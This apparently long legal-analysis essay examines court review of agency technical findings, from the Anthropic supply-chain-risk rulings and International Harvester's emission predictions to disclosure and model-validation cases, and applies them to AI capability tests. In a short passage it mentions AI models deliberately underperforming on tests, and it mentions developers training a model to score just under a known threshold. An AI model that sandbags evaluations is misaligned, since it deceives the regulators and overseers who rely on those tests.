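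Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had criticized the exclusion as overreach at oral argument, dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says her dissent rested on the statutory definition of a supply chain risk. Its summary says she thought Anthropic "did fall within" that definition, but this is probably an error for "did not", because the majority upheld the exclusion on the ground that Anthropic met the definition. If so, she disagreed with her colleagues more about the law than about how Claude works.

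### Why the results differed

The wording of the two statutes explains much of the difference between the courts. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. Lin read it as aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation so as to manipulate its function. A company that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks fits Section 4713 much more easily.

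The majority's reading of section 4713 is still debatable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words point to different threats. The text gives him some support, because section 4713 also lists sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions, and courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it.

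The technical questions differed as well. Lin reviewed a memorandum that mainly alleged interference after delivery, which the evidence showed to be impossible. The D.C. Circuit's stated reasons concern restrictions that Anthropic admits it puts in before delivery. The rulings therefore conflict less about the technology than their results suggest, though they do disagree about the remaining risk from new versions. Lin considered that risk common to many suppliers, while the D.C. Circuit majority tied it to Anthropic's own conduct. A developer challenging a capability finding could likewise prove that the agency's hacking test was broken and still lose, because the agency had also cited weak safeguards.

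The judges drew different conclusions from overlapping records. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the department's reasons in the D.C. case also came largely from an under secretary's memorandum. Lin thought the dispute over the overseas operation was unimportant because Anthropic's chief executive had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to that use, but the majority cited the dispute as a source of real uncertainty. The D.C. case also included a second decision. Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026) reports that the department reaffirmed the exclusion on June 3. The majority held that Anthropic had a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion, whereas Lin was reviewing reasons the department had assembled in a few days.

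The standard of review explains less of the difference between the rulings, because Anthropic challenged both designations as arbitrary. The courts differed more in how far they trusted the government on national security. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion in April, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse quotes its reluctance to manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict". Lin believed that the security rationale was a cover for punishing criticism, so she had little reason to defer to the expertise behind it. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term.

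Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* treats this as a problem of reconciling the census case with *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), in which the Supreme Court largely accepted the government's security rationale for a travel ban. Thayer (2026) takes the other side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the department to buy from another supplier, which Lin accepted it could do, but a weaker reason for treating Anthropic as a potential saboteur.

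### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its decision, before either the same panel or the full court. Anthropic argues that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without requiring evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition also cites the decision's conflict with Lin's ruling. CCIA, a technology industry trade association, also complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

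The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favored the executive, but three cases are limited evidence for a prediction. The exclusion under section 4713 stands for now, despite Anthropic's victory in California. If the full court rehears the case, it could decide what "otherwise manipulate" means without settling how much control Anthropic has over Claude.

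## Predicting what car makers could achieve: International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus

*International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (D.C. Circuit, 1973) is probably the closest precedent for a disputed capability finding, because the EPA was claiming a capability that almost none of the tests had shown. The agency had predicted from adjusted test results that car makers could meet a strict new pollution standard. The court assessed those results, whereas neither Anthropic ruling required a judge to assess a test score.

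### The request and the test cars

In 1970 Congress ordered car makers to cut two pollutants, hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, by at least 90% in their 1975 models. The EPA set the limits at 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, and a car had to stay within them for 50,000 miles. Congress knew that the makers might fail, so it allowed the EPA's Administrator, William Ruckelshaus, to suspend the standards for one year. He first had to find that:

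- a suspension was essential to the public interest or public health
- the makers had tried in good faith to comply
- the applicant had established that effective technology was not available
- neither a study by the National Academy of Sciences nor other information indicated that it was

International Harvester, Ford, General Motors (GM) and Chrysler applied in spring 1972. Ruckelshaus had 60 days to decide, and in May he refused, mainly because he thought the companies had not shown that the technology was unavailable. The Academy had reported in January that the technology was not available at that time, but thought the larger makers might qualify under certain conditions.

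The EPA had data from 500 test cars. Only one, Chrysler's car 333, met the limits, and only if the EPA ignored some high readings that it blamed on an engine malfunction. No car had run the full 50,000 miles. Ruckelshaus complained that companies had used different test procedures, adjusted engines without explanation and seldom repeated a test. He therefore started from the raw results and adjusted them.

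### How each adjustment moved the prediction

For Ford and Chrysler, the EPA used a simple formula:

50,000-mile emissions = 4,000-mile emissions × deterioration factor

A deterioration factor of 1 means the car stays as clean as it was at 4,000 miles, and a factor of 2 means its emissions double.

The EPA first adjusted for lead in the fuel. The cars relied on catalytic converters to burn off pollutants in the exhaust, and lead coats the converter and stops it working. Most companies had tested with almost lead-free fuel, but the EPA expected 1975 fuel to contain an average of 0.03 grams of lead per gallon and at most 0.05, so the adjustment raised the predicted emissions. At the lower lead level, the EPA put the Chrysler car's carbon monoxide emissions at 1.51 grams at 4,000 miles, with a deterioration factor of 1.5. At the higher level, the emissions were 1.66 grams and the factor was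 1.65. Multiplying emissions by the deterioration factor gives about 2.3 and 2.7 grams, both within the limit of 3.4.

The EPA estimated the effect of lead at 4,000 miles from laboratory tests on Ford equipment and applied the result to Chrysler. It assumed that 200 hours on the test rig equaled 4,000 miles of driving, but the equivalent mileage depended on the engine's speed. The companies said that high temperature readings showed the engine had run faster than the EPA assumed, and the EPA said a heavy load could explain them. The court couldn't tell who was right and held that the EPA had to support its method. The same tests suggested that lead had no effect on long-term deterioration. The EPA evidently doubted this, because it added 10% anyway, without explaining the figure.

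The EPA lowered its predicted emissions by making two assumptions about upkeep. It first assumed that drivers would pay for the maintenance that the test cars had received. The court accepted that the EPA could require such maintenance in official tests, but saw no evidence that ordinary drivers would pay for it. The EPA also assumed that owners would replace the converter once, after 25,000 miles. No company had tested a replacement, so the EPA had to assume how much it would reduce emissions. Ruckelshaus admitted that this estimate was imprecise, but the prediction that GM would comply depended on it.

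The deterioration factor mattered most. The EPA calculated an average of 0.80 for hydrocarbons in Ford's cars, meaning they would get cleaner with age. The Academy had used 2.5. With a factor of 0.80, the formula would predict that a car emitting 0.51 grams at 4,000 miles, already over the limit, would comply at 50,000. With 2.5, the car could emit no more than 0.16 grams at 4,000 miles. The EPA never explained why there should be no deterioration. For Chrysler, it got a factor below 1 only after removing readings from car 333 that it attributed to malfunctions outside the converter. The court objected that cars on the road would malfunction too.

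GM had done little testing of the best type of converter, so the EPA estimated emissions for a hypothetical car. It took emissions from GM cars without converters and reduced them by the efficiency of an Engelhard converter that car makers had tested mainly on Fords. The EPA gave no reason to think that the converter would work as well on a GM engine.

The EPA also adjusted upward for differences between prototypes and production cars, and downward for cars that companies had tuned to emit less nitrogen oxide than the law required. But it didn't estimate the error in its final prediction. The Academy had put the margin of error in the companies' data at 20% to 30%, not counting error from the EPA's assumptions. Adding 30% to the Chrysler car's 2.7 grams gives about 3.5, which is over the limit. The EPA based its prediction on one Ford, one Chrysler and the hypothetical GM car, while the Academy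 had based its recommended standard on 55 vehicles. The court noted that the EPA's evidence still wasn't a demonstration, since "we do not yet have one that has worked".

### The burden of showing that the method was reliable

Judge Harold Leventhal, writing for the majority, held that the EPA could rely on predictions, rejecting the companies' broadest argument, that it could consider only technology that already existed. But the companies had carried their initial burden by producing the only actual test results, which showed that they couldn't yet comply. To overcome those results with a prediction, the EPA had to give "a reasoned presentation supporting the reliability of its methodology". Leventhal placed this burden on the EPA because it had developed the method and knew most about it, while the companies would have struggled to prove a negative.

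The EPA argued that the companies hadn't submitted enough evidence. Leventhal answered that they had handed over all the data there was, and that the agency hadn't accused them of bad faith. The agency might have had grounds for suspicion, because the Justice Department had sued the four largest car makers in 1969, alleging that they had conspired to delay pollution controls.

The court also compared the harm the EPA could do by wrongly granting a suspension with the harm it could do by wrongly denying one. If it wrongly granted a suspension, new cars would be dirtier than necessary for a year. The Academy expected this to have a small effect, because 1974 models already had to emit 80% less hydrocarbon and 69% less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars. Leventhal thought strict standards might even increase pollution if buyers disliked the expensive, sluggish 1975 models and kept their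 older, dirtier cars.

Wrongly refusing a suspension could in theory have shut down an industry that supported about one in seven American jobs, though nobody expected that. An EPA official had argued that wrongly refusing was the safer mistake, because the agency could relax the standard later if nobody met it. Leventhal replied that relaxing it late would punish the most advanced company. Ford seemed to be ahead of GM, and if Ford had already prepared to build cleaner cars, its cars would drive worse than those of companies that had fallen behind. He concluded that wrongly refusing was the more harmful mistake, which was one reason he demanded so much of the EPA's method.

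The court did not grant the companies their suspension, because Ruckelshaus had never decided whether they had acted in good faith or whether a suspension served the public interest. It sent the case back and gave him 60 days to reconsider.

### Bazelon and Leventhal on what judges can understand

Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He wrote that he didn't know enough about "dynamometer extrapolations, deterioration factor adjustments, and the like" to say whether the EPA's approach was valid. He thought judges should require the agency to open its method to criticism before deciding, by allowing limited cross-examination and answering opposing views. Scientists and the public could then judge the agency's decision. If 60 days was too short for this, he would have allowed perhaps 30 more.

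Leventhal also admitted to "diffidence" and said in a footnote that he couldn't follow the EPA's graphs on the 200-hour question. But he thought a court had to study even technical evidence closely enough to tell whether the agency had reasoned its way to the decision.

Leventhal's argument is stronger, at least on the facts of this case. An agency can hear every objection and still add an unexplained 10%. Most of the flaws he relied on took little engineering knowledge to spot. A judge can ask why a Ford converter should work equally well on a GM car, or why the EPA used 0.80 when the Academy used 2.5, without understanding catalysts. Bazelon was right, though, that an earlier chance to criticize the method might have avoided the lawsuit. The Supreme Court largely ruled out Bazelon's approach in *Vermont Yankee v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), which generally bars courts from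 inventing procedures that Congress didn't require.

Case (1982), in *Problems in Judicial Review Arising From the Use of Computer Models*, thought the problem of judges' expertise was manageable. He pointed to courts that had hired their own experts or asked the parties for joint technical appendices and explanatory briefs after argument. He also warned that appeals courts, which hear many of these cases directly, cannot hold hearings to take new evidence.

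### The second prediction

Ruckelshaus issued a new decision in April 1973, reprinted in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973). This time the EPA showed the companies its proposed method and changed many of the features they disputed. It analyzed each family of engines instead of relying on the best car. It ran a quarter of a million calculations to simulate how results would vary if the companies repeated their tests, and reported only what it could predict with 95% confidence.

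On that basis, GM could meet the standards with at least 93% of its sales, Ford with 55%, American Motors and International Harvester with 26%, and Chrysler with none. The industry total was 66%, which Ruckelshaus thought was not enough to meet basic demand for cars. He suspended the standards for a year and set interim ones, which in California were strict enough to require converters on new cars. He still thought the technology would probably pass official tests, but said the decisive risk was a breakdown in mass production.

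Chrysler had built the only car out of 500 to meet the limits, yet the EPA now couldn't confidently say that any of the cars Chrysler sold would comply. This supports the court's objection to relying on single cars. But GM did best, even though the 1972 prediction for GM rested on a hypothetical car. Three of the six GM cars that had since finished 50,000 miles met the standards. Because an unreliable method can still lead to a roughly correct conclusion, there is good reason to send a finding back for repair instead of declaring the opposite true.

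### How later courts have used the decision

The D.C. Circuit gave the main later reading of *International Harvester* in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1981), a case about soot from diesel cars. In 1980 the EPA had set a standard for 1985 that depended on a filter nobody had perfected. The best one reported had lasted 12,800 miles, and cars needed one that lasted 50,000. The court upheld the standard. It said that in *International Harvester* the EPA had been reinterpreting unfavorable current data, with little time left before production. In the diesel case, the agency was predicting future progress and could relax the standard before companies committed themselves. It only had to answer theoretical objections, identify the main steps still needed and give plausible reasons for thinking that industry could complete them in time. Judge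 Roger Robb dissented, calling the EPA's reasons "pious hope and speculation".

The 1981 decision also weakened the language about burdens, saying that Leventhal's close scrutiny reflected the risks of error in International Harvester and was not a formal standard of proof. But the court kept stricter review for claims about what current technology can achieve. In those cases, courts had expected the agency to account for variables, check that test conditions were representative and establish the statistical significance of its results.

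In *Natl Petrochem Refn v. EPA* (2002), the D.C. Circuit applied the looser test to another diesel rule. The engine maker Cummins cited a study in which the efficiency of a new pollution control fell from 90% to 75% after 40 hours. The court said that evidence of current technology's shortcomings was not enough to make a prediction of future success arbitrary. Cummins also dismissed a Ford study because it used a laboratory device that burned synthetic gases, but did not explain why this would distort the results, so the court let the EPA rely on the study. A developer that complains that a practice network is unrealistic should expect the same result unless it can explain how the difference affected the score.

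### An allowance for untested elicitation

Suppose the agency in the invented case had measured only 16 successes in 40, or 40%, then added 12 percentage points because a better scaffold would probably help, and reported that the model exceeded the 50% threshold. Like the EPA in 1972, it would be using an adjustment to turn a failed test into a finding of capability.

By analogy with *International Harvester*, the agency should have to show where the 12 points came from. If it measured the gain on a different model, it has repeated the EPA's mistake with the GM car, because the gain can differ between models. On CORE-Bench, switching to Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score by 36 points but lowered Opus 4.1's by nine. The agency should also estimate the error in its 52% figure. The measured score has a standard error of about 8 points. If the allowance has an independent standard error of 10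 points, the combined standard error is nearly 13, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 27% to 77%.

The developer would also benefit from a lesson McGarity and Wagner draw from the EPA cases, that real-world evidence usually prevails over a predictive model's results. But a failed test can be weaker evidence of what an AI model can do than of what a car can do, because some AI models can underperform deliberately. An agency that suspects this should say so and give its evidence, since Leventhal trusted the car makers' data partly because the EPA had declined to accuse them of bad faith.

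The analogy has weaknesses. Congress had given the EPA specific questions to answer, ordered an independent study and provided for a one-year suspension as a safety valve. Leventhal based his view of the burden on that scheme, and a court reviewing a restriction on an AI model might have no comparable statute. The decision also came ten years before *Baltimore Gas*, in which the Supreme Court told courts to be especially deferential about predictions at the frontiers of science.

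Comparing the harm from each kind of error could also favor the agency. A year of slightly dirtier air is a modest harm, but nobody can recall the copies of a dangerous model if the government wrongly clears it and the developer lets anyone download it. A wrongful restriction might cost the developer only a few weeks of sales, as with Fable 5, though a longer one could let competitors overtake the developer.

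An agency might seek the looser review applied in the 1981 case by describing its finding as a prediction about next year's scaffolds. That would be more convincing for a rule that takes effect next year than for an immediate ban, because the 1981 court relied on the time left to correct a mistake. If the better scaffold already exists, the agency also has less excuse than the EPA had for predicting instead of testing. The EPA couldn't test a finished 1975 car in 1972, but an agency with access to the model could probably rerun the 40 tasks within days.

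## Test methods and data that agencies did not disclose

The car makers in *International Harvester* could attack the unexplained 10% because the court had the EPA's calculations. An AI developer may not be able to make a similar challenge. If an agency announces only that a model crossed a threshold, nobody outside the agency can tell whether it allowed the model one try per task or ten. Courts have rejected findings because an agency did not disclose its methods, but nondisclosure has rarely been enough on its own. The challenger has also had to show that the agency relied on the undisclosed material and that earlier disclosure would have allowed the challenger to make a useful objection.

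### The cement tests

The D.C. Circuit's *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) concerned dust from new cement kilns. In December 1971 the EPA set a limit of 0.30 pounds of dust per ton of raw material, relying on its own tests at working plants. The agency's background paper summarized the one successful test but didn't name the plant or describe the method. The manufacturers received the details in April 1972, four months after the EPA adopted the limit.

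One company gave the data to Ralph Striker, an engineer who had worked on pollution controls for cement plants. Heating limestone releases carbon dioxide, so the amount of that gas in the chimney shows how much raw material is going into the kiln. The EPA's gas figures implied about 22 tons of raw material an hour, but its report gave 44. Striker thought the gas measurement was wrong, because raw material is much easier to measure. Correcting it doubled the emissions figure from 0.202 pounds per ton to about 0.404, well over the limit.

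In October 1972 the court sent the case back so that the EPA could respond. The agency put Striker's analysis in the file but didn't comment on it. Judge Leventhal, who also wrote *International Harvester*, said the court was not competent to decide whether Striker was right, but that the EPA had to answer him. He objected to rules based on data that, to a critical degree, is "known only to the agency". He also refused to let the EPA's lawyers disown the tests after the agency had cited them as its reasons.

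The manufacturers had also found smaller mistakes, such as somebody pouring the liquid from one test run into a beaker from another. Leventhal held that a critic must show why a mistake could have affected the result. Striker had done this, but the complaint about the beaker included no such explanation. Similarly, a developer would gain little from learning that one of the agency's 26 successes was a scoring error, because 25 is still above the threshold of 20. It would gain much more from learning that the agency had allowed ten tries.

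Leventhal sent the case back again but didn't suspend the limit. He accepted that a tight deadline can prevent an agency from publishing everything with its proposal, but said the agency should then disclose the rest when it can and take comments on it. The EPA eventually answered the manufacturers' criticisms, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the limits in *Portland Cement Ass'n v. Train* (1975).

### A crash-risk curve published too late

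The challengers won more in the D.C. Circuit's *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, Inc. v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2007). The federal truck-safety agency had raised the daily driving limit from 10 hours to 11 and let drivers restart their weekly count of hours after 34 hours off duty. The court cancelled those rules in 2004 because the agency had ignored drivers' health. The court also doubted the agency's model of crash risk, which treated driving as no more tiring than resting. In 2005 the agency reissued both changes with a revised model, and published the new method only with the final rule.

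In a study of fatal truck crashes that the agency had commissioned, 4.4% of crashes in the tenth hour of driving involved a tired driver, as did 9.6% in the eleventh hour and 25% in the thirteenth hour or later. The agency fitted a smooth curve to these figures and plotted the 25% at hour 17. Moving that high point to the right flattened the curve, so the eleventh hour came out only about 30% riskier than the tenth instead of more than twice as risky.

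The agency then divided each hour's risk by the average for the first eleven hours, also without explanation. This can't have caused the smaller jump, because dividing both hours' risks by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged. But it shows how many choices an agency can make in turning test results into the number it uses.

The consumer group Public Citizen challenged the longer driving day and the 34-hour restart. The drivers' association that gave the case its name lost a separate challenge. The agency argued that everybody knew it would have to add the effect of driving time, because the court had criticized it for leaving that out. The court replied that nobody could have predicted how the agency would do it. An agency does not have to invite further comment when it keeps its method and adds data that merely confirm its earlier results, but this method was new.

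Public Citizen also had to show that the late disclosure had harmed it, because the APA requires courts to consider whether an error was prejudicial. It had to show only that it could mount a "credible challenge", not that its comments would have changed the rule, and its criticism of the curve was enough. A government lawyer eventually explained that crashes after the twelfth hour had happened, on average, at about hour 17. That may have been a sensible reason, but under *Chenery* the court couldn't rely on it because the agency hadn't given it when it issued the rule.

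The court cancelled both provisions, a stronger remedy than the cement makers got. It did so partly because of the secrecy and partly because the agency did not explain important steps when it published them. Public Citizen (2012) returned to the same court five years later to challenge another version of the rules.

### Raw data behind published studies

The same court has rejected industry requests for data beyond an agency's own tests and methods. In *American Trucking Associations, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Cir. 2002), industry groups challenging limits on fine particles in the air wanted the EPA to obtain and publish the data behind key studies. They suspected that other pollutants or the weather explained the illnesses that the studies linked to fine particles. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to publish the data it relied on, but the court accepted that the agency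 had relied on the studies' results, not the raw data.

The court agreed with the EPA that a general duty to obtain raw data would be "impractical and unnecessary". Researchers often own their data or have promised participants confidentiality, so such a duty would force the agency to ignore much relevant science. The challengers hadn't claimed that they couldn't get the studies themselves, or that peer review had been inadequate.

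*Coalition of Battery Recyclers Association v. EPA* involved a narrower request. The EPA had tightened its limit on lead in the air, partly because of a study that pooled data on lead in children's blood and their IQ scores. The study contained errors, and the industry asked for its raw data. The D.C. Circuit (2010) held that asking for one set of data instead of many made no difference. The EPA had also explained that the errors didn't affect the parts of the study it had used, and that other researchers had re-analyzed the data and confirmed the disputed relationship.

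Under these cases, an agency that makes a rule must disclose the tests it ran or commissioned if they are critical to the rule, along with the method it used to draw a conclusion from them. It can cite outside scientists' published results without collecting their raw data. That might change if the agency already had the raw data and kept it out of the record, but nobody alleged this in the lead case.

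A CAISI test used to justify a rule would be treated like the cement tests, so the developer could ask for the number of attempts, the token budget, the scaffold and the scoring rules. If the agency instead cited a published study by METR, the developer probably couldn't insist that the agency obtain METR's logs. The developer could still argue that a company's blog post deserves less trust than a peer-reviewed study, especially because a faulty grading program can make a published score meaningless.

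The Amazon report on Fable 5 falls between these two categories. Outsiders wrote it, but they gave it to the government privately. It seems closer to the cement tests because the public couldn't read its results or the data behind them.

### Whether the APA requires disclosure

*American Radio Relay League v. FCC* shows the disclosure rule's strength and its weakness. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had allowed internet service over power lines, which amateur radio operators feared would interfere with their signals. The FCC relied on five field studies by its own staff but blacked out parts of them. One blacked-out page was headed "New Information Arguing for Caution". In 2008, the D.C. Circuit read the missing passages privately and ordered the FCC to publish the complete studies and take comments. The court noted that such omissions may make an agency's results impossible to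 reproduce.

The FCC had invoked an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) that protects internal deliberations. The court held that the agency couldn't use this exemption to withhold scientific studies it had publicly relied on. But the FCC gave no other reason for confidentiality, so the decision doesn't settle what happens when the withheld material is classified.

Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, accepted that precedent required disclosure but thought the precedent was wrong. Section 553 of the APA requires an agency to announce the content of a proposed rule, or at least the issues it raises, but doesn't mention test data. Kavanaugh thought *Vermont Yankee*, which the Supreme Court decided five years after *Portland Cement*, barred courts from adding such a duty. He concluded that the disclosure rule "stands on a shaky legal foundation", although it might sometimes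 be good policy.

The majority answered that section 553 also gives the public an opportunity to comment, which is of little use if the agency hides the evidence. Judge David Tatel argued separately that section 706 requires courts to review "the whole record", which includes all of any study the agency relied on, even the parts that hurt its case. Tatel's argument has a firmer basis in the statute's text, but it helps a developer less because disclosure in court can come after the restriction has taken effect.

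The Supreme Court has never decided whether the *Portland Cement* disclosure rule is valid, and Justice Kavanaugh, who criticized the rule as a D.C. Circuit judge, now sits on the Court. A developer would therefore be unwise to rely on *Portland Cement* alone.

The rule also applies only when an agency has to invite comments. An order against one company usually isn't a rule, and section 553 exempts military and foreign affairs functions. The export-control statute makes both section 553 and section 706 inapplicable, so neither argument would have got Anthropic the evidence behind the June letter.

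The Constitution may require more disclosure. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farms near a Navy site. The D.C. Circuit held that the company should have had access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. Judge Lin's due process ruling for Anthropic follows similar reasoning. But *Ralls* gave the company no right to the classified evidence, and a finding about a model's hacking ability may rest largely on such evidence.

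### The Information Quality Act and the 2025 science order

Two other federal measures address reproducibility, but a challenger is unlikely to win a lawsuit based on either. Congress passed the Information Quality Act in 2000 as a short provision in a spending bill. The Act required the White House budget office to issue guidelines on the quality of information that agencies publish, and required agencies to let affected people request corrections. The 2002 guidelines call for agencies to disclose enough about their data and methods for qualified outsiders to substantially reproduce influential scientific results. Where privacy or trade secrets prevent this, agencies are supposed to carry out especially rigorous checks and document them.

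A developer could therefore ask CAISI to correct a published report, but it probably couldn't sue if CAISI refused. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), salt producers wanted data from a government-funded study of salt and blood pressure. The Fourth Circuit held that the Information Quality Act doesn't give anyone a legal right to information or to its correctness.

Lawyers for the Association of Battery Recyclers (2010) had asked the EPA in October 2008 for the data, methods and calculations behind information it had published, and were still waiting in July 2010. They told the agency that a recent D.C. Circuit decision, *Prime Time v. Vilsack*, recognized a right to challenge such a failure to respond. That reading was generous, because the court had rejected Prime Time's claim under an exemption for adjudications in the Information Quality Act guidelines. In 2015 the same court noted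 that almost every court to consider the question had found that the Act creates no rights for outsiders.

President Trump's Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (May 2025), is more demanding. It starts from many researchers' belief that science faces a "reproducibility crisis". The University of Texas Libraries' *Gold Standard Science* lists nine criteria for federal science, including that it be reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, and subject to unbiased peer review. The order directs agencies to publish the data and predictive models behind influential scientific information, including source code, subject to policies that protect national security and confidential business information. The law firm Carlton Fields notes that the order doesn't cover the non-scientific aspects of agency decisions. The choice of a threshold would arguably be one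 of those.

A company almost certainly can't enforce the order directly because, like most executive orders, it disclaims any intention to create rights against the government. Both measures could still help a developer that can sue on other grounds. If an agency's own guidance calls for reproducible results and the agency publishes only a pass rate without explaining why, the developer can cite the departure as evidence of poor reasoning. But the Act covers only information that an agency disseminates, so an agency can avoid it by publishing nothing.

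### The undisclosed US testing framework

Much of the government's testing of AI models is now secret. CAISI halted publication of its assessments in June 2026, Transformer reported. The office's earlier reports disclosed methods that critics could check. For example, critics can object to the simple scaffold used to test DeepSeek V4 Pro only because CAISI disclosed it. A developer who receives only a result can't raise that kind of objection.

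The classified process for identifying "covered frontier models" is even less open. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported on September 3 that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies for records about the process. The agencies released the first records within two weeks. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. The legible parts showed little more than that the White House science director and chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that secrecy invites corruption and avoidable mistakes.

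The two sides reached an agreement later in September, but it didn't lead to the release of the main documents. The Office of the National Cyber Director wrote to Protect Democracy in the autumn declining to release them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The refusal doesn't invalidate any finding, because a FOIA case decides whether the public can read a document, not whether an agency reasoned well. A government victory in that case also wouldn't settle what a developer could see when challenging a restriction, since the FCC lost on its redactions despite citing a FOIA exemption. There is little to challenge for now, because the framework is voluntary and an agency has no general duty to publish tests that it hasn't used to justify a binding decision.

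That would change if the Commerce Department made a rule requiring licenses for every covered frontier model. The secret benchmark would be as important to that rule as the fatigue curve was to the driving limits, and the developer could invoke *Portland Cement*. The government would answer that the material was classified and that the rule concerned military or foreign affairs. A court might well accept this as a reason to withhold the test tasks, but it should be harder to persuade if the government wouldn't give even an unclassified outline of its method.

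### Security and partial disclosure

The government has good reasons to keep some test methods and data secret. Publishing a task built around an unpatched security flaw would reveal the flaw to attackers. A scaffold that maximizes a model's hacking ability is itself a hacking tool. Published tasks would also end up in training data, and a developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just under it.

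These reasons don't justify withholding everything. Attackers learn almost nothing from knowing that an agency allowed ten tries, used 50 million tokens, removed the safeguards or had a margin of error of 15 points. A developer would need these details first, and the agency could put them in an unclassified summary. For anything it must withhold, the agency could borrow the approach of the 2002 guidelines by running extra checks, such as a test with a second scaffold, and documenting them for a judge.

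Outside assessors are another possibility. Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists names four candidates among the federally funded research centers, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a MITRE center for national security engineering. They already have secure facilities and government contracts, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and resources but considers this manageable. A bigger concern is that the centers depend on the government. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would choose them, and the NSA, whose work they would check, is part of that department.

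An assessor also has less incentive than a developer to look for mistakes. The judges in the cement case had the EPA's figures, but an engineer working for the industry had to point out that 22 tons and 44 tons couldn't both be right. A judge reading a classified test report alone would be in a worse position. The government could therefore let a few of the developer's lawyers and engineers obtain clearances and examine the test if they agreed not to share the tasks with colleagues who train models. If the agency ran the test on the developer's own servers, the company has already received the tasks, so there is much less reason to keep them from its cleared engineers.

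## Air-pollution models that were unvalidated or did not fit

An agency can disclose its whole method and still use it where it doesn't fit. Companies and states have often sued the EPA on this ground, because the agency forecasts pollution with models that it can't tailor to every chimney and chemical. Judges have let the EPA simplify a great deal, but they have ruled against it when a challenger showed a specific mismatch with known facts and the agency had no good answer. A capability finding could be challenged on the same ground if an agency uses a general benchmark to conclude that an AI model can do one particular dangerous thing.

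### Two power plants on Lake Erie

The Sixth Circuit's *State of Ohio v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1986) concerned sulfur dioxide from the Eastlake and Avon Lake power plants near Cleveland. In 1976 the EPA had limited their emissions using a predictive model called Urban RAM. The plants' owner used measurements of the surrounding air to show that Urban RAM's forecasts were too high. The EPA accepted this, and in 1980 it set new limits using another predictive model, CRSTER. Eastlake's limit rose from 1.43 to 5.65 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat, and Avon Lake's rose from 1.15 to as much as 4.65.

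CRSTER treats smoke as a plume that spreads upward and outward as it drifts, and calculates its concentration at 180 points around the plant. The model makes simplifying assumptions, for example about how steady the wind is. These can fail near a shoreline, because air over cold water behaves differently from air over warm land.

Four northeastern states and an Ohio lung association argued that CRSTER predicted too little pollution, which made the new limits too loose. They had some evidence from the EPA, which had checked CRSTER at four other plants, three in southern Ohio and one on Cape Cod Bay, and called it "generally accurate within a factor of 2". At those plants, CRSTER had consistently underestimated the second-highest 24-hour concentration of the year. That concentration determined whether a place complied, because its air could exceed the 24-hour limit of 0.14 parts per million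 only once a year. If CRSTER predicted 0.10, a twofold error could mean that the real figure was 0.20.

The EPA adopted CRSTER after abandoning another predictive model that had failed a local check, but nobody had compared CRSTER's forecasts with measurements at Eastlake or Avon Lake. All sides seemed to agree that the lake significantly affected how the gas spread, but the record contained nothing about how. The court held that relying on CRSTER was arbitrary, and noted that the EPA's own guidelines encouraged checks against measured data.

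The Sixth Circuit at first told the parties to propose a testing program and interim limits. On rehearing later that year, it reaffirmed its ruling but sent the whole matter back to the EPA, as the agency and some of the petitioners had asked. It said Congress had wanted a "searching review" of such methods, but stressed that it was not requiring the EPA to validate every predictive model at every site. It also objected that the EPA had allowed "400% more" sulfur dioxide without any testing. The new limits were about four times the old ones, which is an increase of about 300%, not 400%.

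The states' complaint resembles an allegation of under-elicitation. Suppose an agency tests an AI model in a simple scaffold and licenses it for export. If the same scaffold had understated what four earlier AI models could do, a challenger could cite *Ohio* to argue that the agency should have checked the result in a better scaffold. That check would be much faster than validating CRSTER on site, which would have taken at least a year of measurements. But the challenger would need a decision that courts can review. In *Ohio*, the EPA had issued new limits. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts presume that they can't review an agency's choice not to take enforcement action.

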